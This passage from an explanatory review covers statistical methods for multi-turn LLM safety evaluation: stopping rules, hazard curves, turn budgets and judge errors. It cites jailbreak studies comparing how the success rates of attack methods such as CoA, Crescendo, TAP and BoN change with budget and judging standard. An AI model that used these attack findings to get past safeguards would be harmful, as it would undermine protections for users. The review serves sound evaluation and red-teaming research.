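PROBE achieved this although it could run only about one task in eight. With targets of 85% and 80%, its coverage was also within one percentage point of the target. Its average bound varied more between repetitions, with a standard deviation of about 20 steps, compared with 2 for either weighted method.

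The paper's main comparison uses the baseline with the penalty, which counts every skipped task as an extra error. The researchers added the penalty because the simple version fell short of the target. Their code keeps the calibration level between 0 and 1, which can cut off the large upward jumps meant to offset many small steps down. But the penalty overcorrects so much that the average bound is close to the maximum of 300. Much of the difference in tightness therefore reflects a very cautious baseline. PROBE's advantage in coverage is more convincing, because neither version of the baseline came as close to 90%.

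Further tests showed that neither the penalty nor PROBE's different scaling of the updates was enough to explain its results. But as the researchers acknowledge, these tests do not isolate the budget allocation, so they don't show that looking one task ahead is better than spending whatever the running budget allows.

### MiCP and an error allowance for each turn

A stopping rule can also keep a guarantee without random continuation. *Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (Zhou, Nguyen et al., 2026) presents MiCP, which always stops as soon as the evidence passes a threshold. It can do this because the evaluator first runs a set of calibration questions through every turn to find out how often each threshold would stop too soon.

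MiCP is for systems that answer questions by searching for information over several turns. On each turn, the system retrieves passages, removes those that seem irrelevant and samples 15 answers. It then stops or searches again, for at most three retrieval turns. MiCP returns a set of possible answers and adds the label "Can't Answer" if the system has used all its turns. The set is right if it contains the correct answer, or if it contains the label and no turn would have produced the correct answer.

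The stopping signal is how much the 15 answers agree. MiCP measures this with normalised entropy, which is 0 if all the answers are the same and 1 if they are all different. If 12 answers are "Paris" and three are "Lyon", the entropy is about 0.18.

A wrong stop occurs when the answers agree before the correct one has appeared. The set then contains neither the correct answer nor the label. For each turn, MiCP looks at the calibration questions that are still running without a correct answer, and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share αₜ of them would stop. These shares have to satisfy

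Σ uₜαₜ ≤ uα,

where uₜ is the share of running questions for which the correct answer has not appeared by turn t, u is the share for which it never appears, and α is the permitted error rate overall.

Suppose the permitted error rate is 10%, three turns are possible, and the correct answer never appears for 30% of questions. Wrong stops may then affect at most 3% of all questions. If 60% of questions have no correct answer after the first turn and 40% have none after the second, the evaluator could divide the allowance like this:

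| Turn | No correct answer yet | Share of these allowed to stop | Allowance used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 2% | 1.2 points |
| 2 | 40% | 3% | 1.2 points |
| 3 | 30% | 2% | 0.6 points |

MiCP can also leave out a correct answer that did appear. It keeps only answers that are frequent enough, with a cutoff that drops the correct one for at most 10% of the questions where it appeared before the stop. The correct answer appears for at most 70% of all questions, so these omissions add at most 7 percentage points to the error rate. Adding the 3 points for wrong stops gives the permitted 10.

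The evaluator can use more of the allowance on early turns, which saves more turns on easy questions, or keep it for later. Zhou and colleagues chose how to divide the allowance by trying many combinations on 300 questions. They used another 300 for calibration and 300 for testing, and repeated this with three models on five datasets, using two search methods on one of the datasets.

Coverage was at or above the target in nearly every case. The amount of searching saved was more modest and varied a lot, as these averages over error rates from 5% to 25% show:

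| Model and dataset | Retrieval turns, out of 3 | Answers in the set |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 1.8 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, HotpotQA | 2.6 | 11 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, MuSiQue | 2.7 | 43 |
| Gemma 2 9B, TriviaQA | 2.9 | 3 |
| GPT-4o mini, Natural Questions | 3.0 | 6 |

Across all the combinations, MiCP used 2.6 turns on average, a reduction of 13%. When Zhou and colleagues chose the allowances purely to minimise turns, the reduction rose to 21%. Coverage alone does not make a set useful, since a set of 43 answers may well contain the correct one but hardly helps anyone who needs to know which it is.

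These savings don't count the 1,800 retrieval turns used for calibration, which runs 600 questions for three turns each. At the average saving of about 0.4 turns per question, the system has to answer roughly 4,700 more questions to make up for them. Calibration can be worthwhile for a system that answers questions every day, but probably not for a single evaluation of a few hundred items.

The guarantee also depends on new questions and replies resembling those in the calibration set. If the target model changes, the thresholds may stop many questions too early. An evaluator can't detect this from the stopped runs, because their later turns have a reach probability of zero, but can check for it by continuing a random 5% of those runs. If 1,000 runs stop without a correct answer, about 50 would continue. If four of those later produced the correct answer, the evaluator would estimate that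 stopping early had lost 80 correct answers, with a typical error of about 40.

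## How risk changes by turn, and what budgets and judges do to the result

Looking ahead helps only if later turns differ from the next one, so its value depends on how the hazard changes during a conversation. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* measured that change in 84,540 runs. An agent could end its run at any of 20 steps by taking a small reward, which counted as the event, or wait until the end for one twice as large. The runs covered eight models and 64 combinations of conditions, such as whether the agent played a child or an adult.

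About 6.2% of runs ended at the first step and 17.6% had ended by step 20. The hazard over the last 19 steps therefore averaged about 0.7% per step, a ninth of its initial value. An evaluator who measured only the first step and assumed a constant hazard would predict that 72% of runs end by step 20, about four times the true figure.

The pooled curve doesn't describe any single model well. Of the 13,780 early endings classified by the agent's stated reason, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite produced 4,545 and GPT-4o mini only 15. Gemini and DeepSeek 3.1, which both had an early peak in the hazard, together produced 57%. For Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small, the hazard rose again in the last six steps, which a horizon of ten would have missed. The odds of ending the run at a given step were also 8.65 times as high for an agent playing a child as for one playing an adult.

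That last figure comes from a regression in which each factor multiplies the odds by the same amount at every step. This regression cannot represent one target model whose risk rises late and another whose risk falls, so an evaluator planning a stopping rule needs a separate curve for each. The grouping by shape is rough, since the paper describes Qwen3-235B as near-flat in one place and as having an early peak in another. Waiting for a reward is a much simpler task than most safety tests, so the exact hazards probably don't carry over to those tests.

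### Attack success over 15 rounds

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured security failures over repeated rounds. They used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as both attackers and targets, in all nine pairings. They ran each pairing five times on each of 21 scenarios, for a total of 945 runs of up to 15 rounds, and stopped each run at the first success.

In the first round, the success rate was between 0% and 1%, depending on the target model. Within 15 rounds it was between 7.9% and 16.8%. An earlier abstract by Jain and colleagues gave 8.3% to 19.0%, which the full paper revises. The counts at different cutoffs show roughly how the hazard moved:

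| Rounds | Runs without a success at the start | New successes | Average hazard per round | Rounds used per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 945 | 3 | 0.3% | 315 |
| 2–3 | 942 | 32 | 1.7% | 58 |
| 4–5 | 910 | 13 | 0.7% | 140 |
| 6–10 | 897 | 37 | 0.8% | 120 |
| 11–15 | 860 | 23 | 0.5% | 185 |

Suppose an evaluator is willing to use up to 150 rounds to find one success. Under the greedy rule, the evaluator never starts, because the first round yields only one success per 315 rounds. Looking three rounds ahead fixes this, since the first three rounds together yield one success per 80. The best cutoff in the table is ten rounds, because the last five take more than 150 rounds per success.

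Each round was a separate conversation, not a turn within one. The target model started each round in a fresh session, while the attacker kept a record of earlier rounds. In a separate test, attackers with this record succeeded in 13 of 36 runs and attackers without it in none of 36, so the rounds were far from independent. Letting the target model remember earlier rounds as well, with the attacker's instructions unchanged, reduced success from 31 of 54 runs to 17 of 54. Evaluators should therefore not use the hazards in the table to plan a test with a different memory setup.

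### Rankings that change with the budget

The horizon can change which model looks safer. After ten rounds, Jain and colleagues had recorded 23 successes against Opus and 21 against GPT-5.4, out of 315 runs each. After 15 rounds, the counts were 25 and 30. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, but other studies found much larger reversals.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, compared five multi-turn attack methods on 159 harmful requests. The ample budget followed each method's original settings, with up to 50 interactions per request. The limited budget allowed ten. They also compared each method's own judge with a stricter standard, under which three judges had to agree that the attack had succeeded. The success rates against GPT-5 were:

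| Method | Ample budget, own judge | Limited budget, own judge | Ample budget, three judges | Limited budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoA | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| FITD | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| XTeaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Under the original settings, CoA ranked first and Crescendo last. With the limited budget and three judges, Crescendo ranked second on GPT-5 and first on the other three target models. Each rate is based on 159 requests and has a standard error of up to 4 percentage points, so the large changes are not noise. The limited budget also ruled out restarts and capped retries at three per turn, so the number of interactions alone doesn't explain the changes.

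*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 attack methods using the same number of calls to the target model, and found that which method did better could depend on that number. Each call was a separate request, not a turn in a conversation, and testing stopped at the first success. On Llama 3.1 8B, the TAP method succeeded on 60.5% of 200 harmful requests within five calls, compared with 43.5% for the BoN method. Within 100 calls, BoN succeeded on 96.0% and TAP on 91.5%.

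The lead at five calls is clear, but the lead at 100 is only nine requests and may be partly chance. The reversal also depends on the target model. On GPT-4o, TAP was still ahead at 100 calls, 85.0% to 54.5%.

Even on Llama, an evaluator who pays for each call might prefer TAP, which averaged 16.2 calls per request, compared with 27.4 for BoN. These averages count each unsuccessful request as 100 calls, the limit, so a higher limit would raise them. They also leave out calls to the attacking model, which He and colleagues track separately. ReNeLLM needed the fewest target calls but generally needed more calls to the attacking model than the other methods, so the most efficient method depends on which calls the evaluator pays for.

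### Forecasting a larger budget

An evaluator can also forecast the result of a larger test from a small number of samples. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this called SABER. The researchers made 100 independent attempts at each of 159 harmful requests and predicted how many requests would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. This takes 15,900 attempts instead of 159,000.

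Across 12 combinations of attack, target model and judge, the mean error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. The largest error was 6.05 points. The mean is calculated from the 12 errors in the paper's results, and differs from the 1.25 given in its introduction.

The baseline is easy to beat because it predicts almost no change between 100 and 1,000 attempts, and most of its error is the increase it fails to predict. It estimates each request's success rate from that request's first 100 attempts. A request with no successes gets a rate of zero, so the baseline predicts that it will never succeed. A request with one success gets a rate of 1%, which makes a success within 1,000 attempts almost certain.

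SABER instead assumes that success rates vary across requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. It estimates both from the number of successes on each request. For large numbers of attempts, the share of requests without a success then falls as a power law:

share after N attempts ≈ share after n attempts × (n/N)^α.

A small α means that many requests have very low success rates, so the share of requests with no success falls slowly as attempts increase. (One passage in the paper states the reverse, which contradicts this formula.) In one test on GPT-4.1 mini, about 23% of requests had no success after 100 attempts. The forecast corresponds to an α of about one third, so 46% of those requests, or 10.6% of all requests, would still have no success after 1,000 attempts, but the true figure was 7.4%.

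The forecast requires four assumptions:

- Attempts at the same request are independent and have a constant success rate.
- The attack, target model and judge stay the same.
- The requests come from the same population as those in the forecast.
- Success rates across requests follow a Beta distribution.

The last assumption is the hardest to check, because α depends mainly on requests with very low success rates. A request with a success rate of 1 in 10,000 fails all 100 attempts 99% of the time, so it is hard to tell apart from a request that can never succeed. If 5% of requests could never succeed, SABER would still predict that the share without a success eventually falls towards zero. Feng and colleagues found that the Beta distribution fitted their data well enough for forecasts up to 1,000 attempts, but this is little evidence that it would work for forecasts up to a million.

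The first assumption rules out forecasting later turns from earlier ones in the same conversation. An evaluator can still use SABER by treating each whole conversation as one attempt, if every conversation starts afresh and has the same horizon. SABER then forecasts how many prompts would fail at least once in 1,000 conversations of that length.

SABER also predicts what the judge would report, which may differ from what the target model did. For one attack on Llama 3.1 8B, one judge put the success rate within 1,000 attempts at 97.6% and another at 88.0%. This difference is larger than any of SABER's 12 errors.

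### Judge errors add up

A judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe replies sounds accurate. But if its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one reply in a safe 20-turn conversation is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. The chance grows quickly with the number of replies:

| Safe replies wrongly flagged | 5 turns | 20 turns | 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.2% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 63% |
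| 1% | 4.9% | 18% | over 99.9% |

If the errors cluster in certain conversations, fewer conversations are affected, but the evaluator cannot count on that.

A rule that stops at the first flag makes the judge's errors permanent. Suppose the true hazard is 0.1% on each of 20 turns, so about 2% of conversations contain an unsafe reply. The judge catches every unsafe reply but wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 conversations, the rule stops about 198 at a flag, and only 18 of those flags are correct. The evaluator reports a failure rate of almost 20%, about ten times the true rate. About two of the 180 falsely flagged conversations would have produced an unsafe reply later.

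Missed failures are easier to recover from. If the judge overlooks an unsafe reply, the conversation continues, and the judge may catch a later one. The recorded event time is then too late, but the conversation still counts as a failure.

The simplest remedy is to check each flag before ending the conversation. In the example, this means checking about 200 replies instead of all 18,000. If a flag is wrong, the conversation can resume from the saved transcript.

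If the conversation cannot resume, the evaluator can treat it as censored at the false flag. The 18 real failures in about 18,000 turns then give the correct hazard of 0.1% per turn. This works only if false flags are unrelated to whether the conversation would have failed later. But a judge is probably more likely to flag borderline replies, and conversations with borderline replies may be more likely to fail.

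In the study by Jain and colleagues, 13 of the 945 runs stopped at events that did not count under the final scoring rules. The overall success rate is 11.4% if none of these runs would have succeeded later, and 12.8% if all of them would have. A broader scoring rule had a bigger effect, increasing the number of successes from 108 to 152. It also reversed the order of two target models, as successes against Opus rose from 25 to 48 and those against GPT-5.4 rose from 30 to 34.

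Requiring several judges to agree removes many false flags but also misses more real failures. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, this requirement reduced FITD's success rate against GPT-5 from 71.1% to 12.0%. Some of that drop may be due to early stopping. If a run ended as soon as a lenient judge reported success, it could not produce a later reply that might have convinced all three judges. A fair test of the stricter standard would use it to decide when to stop each run as well as to score the result.

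Censoring weights amplify judge errors, since one false flag in a conversation with a weight of 10 adds ten false failures to the estimate. The guarantees for predictive bounds also apply to the event as the judge reports it. Maor Lotan and colleagues assume a reliable judge and leave robustness to judge errors for future work.

### Average and strict budgets

How far a single evaluation can go over an average budget depends on the number and length of its runs. Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 prompts, each starting a 100-turn conversation, and can pay for 50,000 turns. If they toss a fair coin for each prompt and run the conversation only on heads, they use 50,000 turns on average. Ignoring conversations that end early, they go over budget in almost half of all evaluations, and by more than 2,600 turns in about 5%.

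The risk of exceeding the budget is greater with a few long runs. With ten prompts and 10,000 samples for each, the average total is again 50,000, but the evaluator has a 38% chance of going over budget, and any overrun is at least 10,000 samples.

In the software engineering test by Maor Lotan and colleagues, with an 85% coverage target, the penalised baseline had a planned budget of 15,000 steps but used an average of 15,586 over ten repetitions, with a standard deviation of 2,169.

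An evaluator with a strict turn limit can lower the reach probabilities to leave some turns in reserve. In the example with 1,000 prompts, a probability of 0.474 instead of 0.5 keeps the total within 50,000 turns in about 95% of evaluations. To stay within the limit every time, the evaluator can choose exactly 500 of the 1,000 prompts at random. The weights are still 2 and the estimate is still unbiased, but a guarantee that assumes a separate coin toss for each prompt does not automatically apply.

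Running prompts in order until the budget is spent also stays within the limit, but it can distort the result. If the jailbreak prompts come last, they are the most likely to be left out, and their recorded reach probabilities are then too high. Shuffling the prompts first prevents this from affecting one type of prompt more than another.

A strict limit can also leave part of the budget unused. The strict version of PROBE reserves the full length of each run and does not return unused steps to the budget if the run ends early. An evaluator can return those steps and still stay within the limit, but the reach probabilities of later conversations then depend on earlier results. The evaluator therefore has to record these probabilities as they change.

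An average budget suits an organisation that runs many evaluations and pays the combined bill, since underspending on one tends to offset overspending on another. A strict budget suits an evaluator with prepaid credit or a fixed deadline. Comparisons of stopping rules should use the turns actually taken, because a rule that uses 10% more turns than planned can reduce its typical error by about 5% without making better decisions about when to stop.
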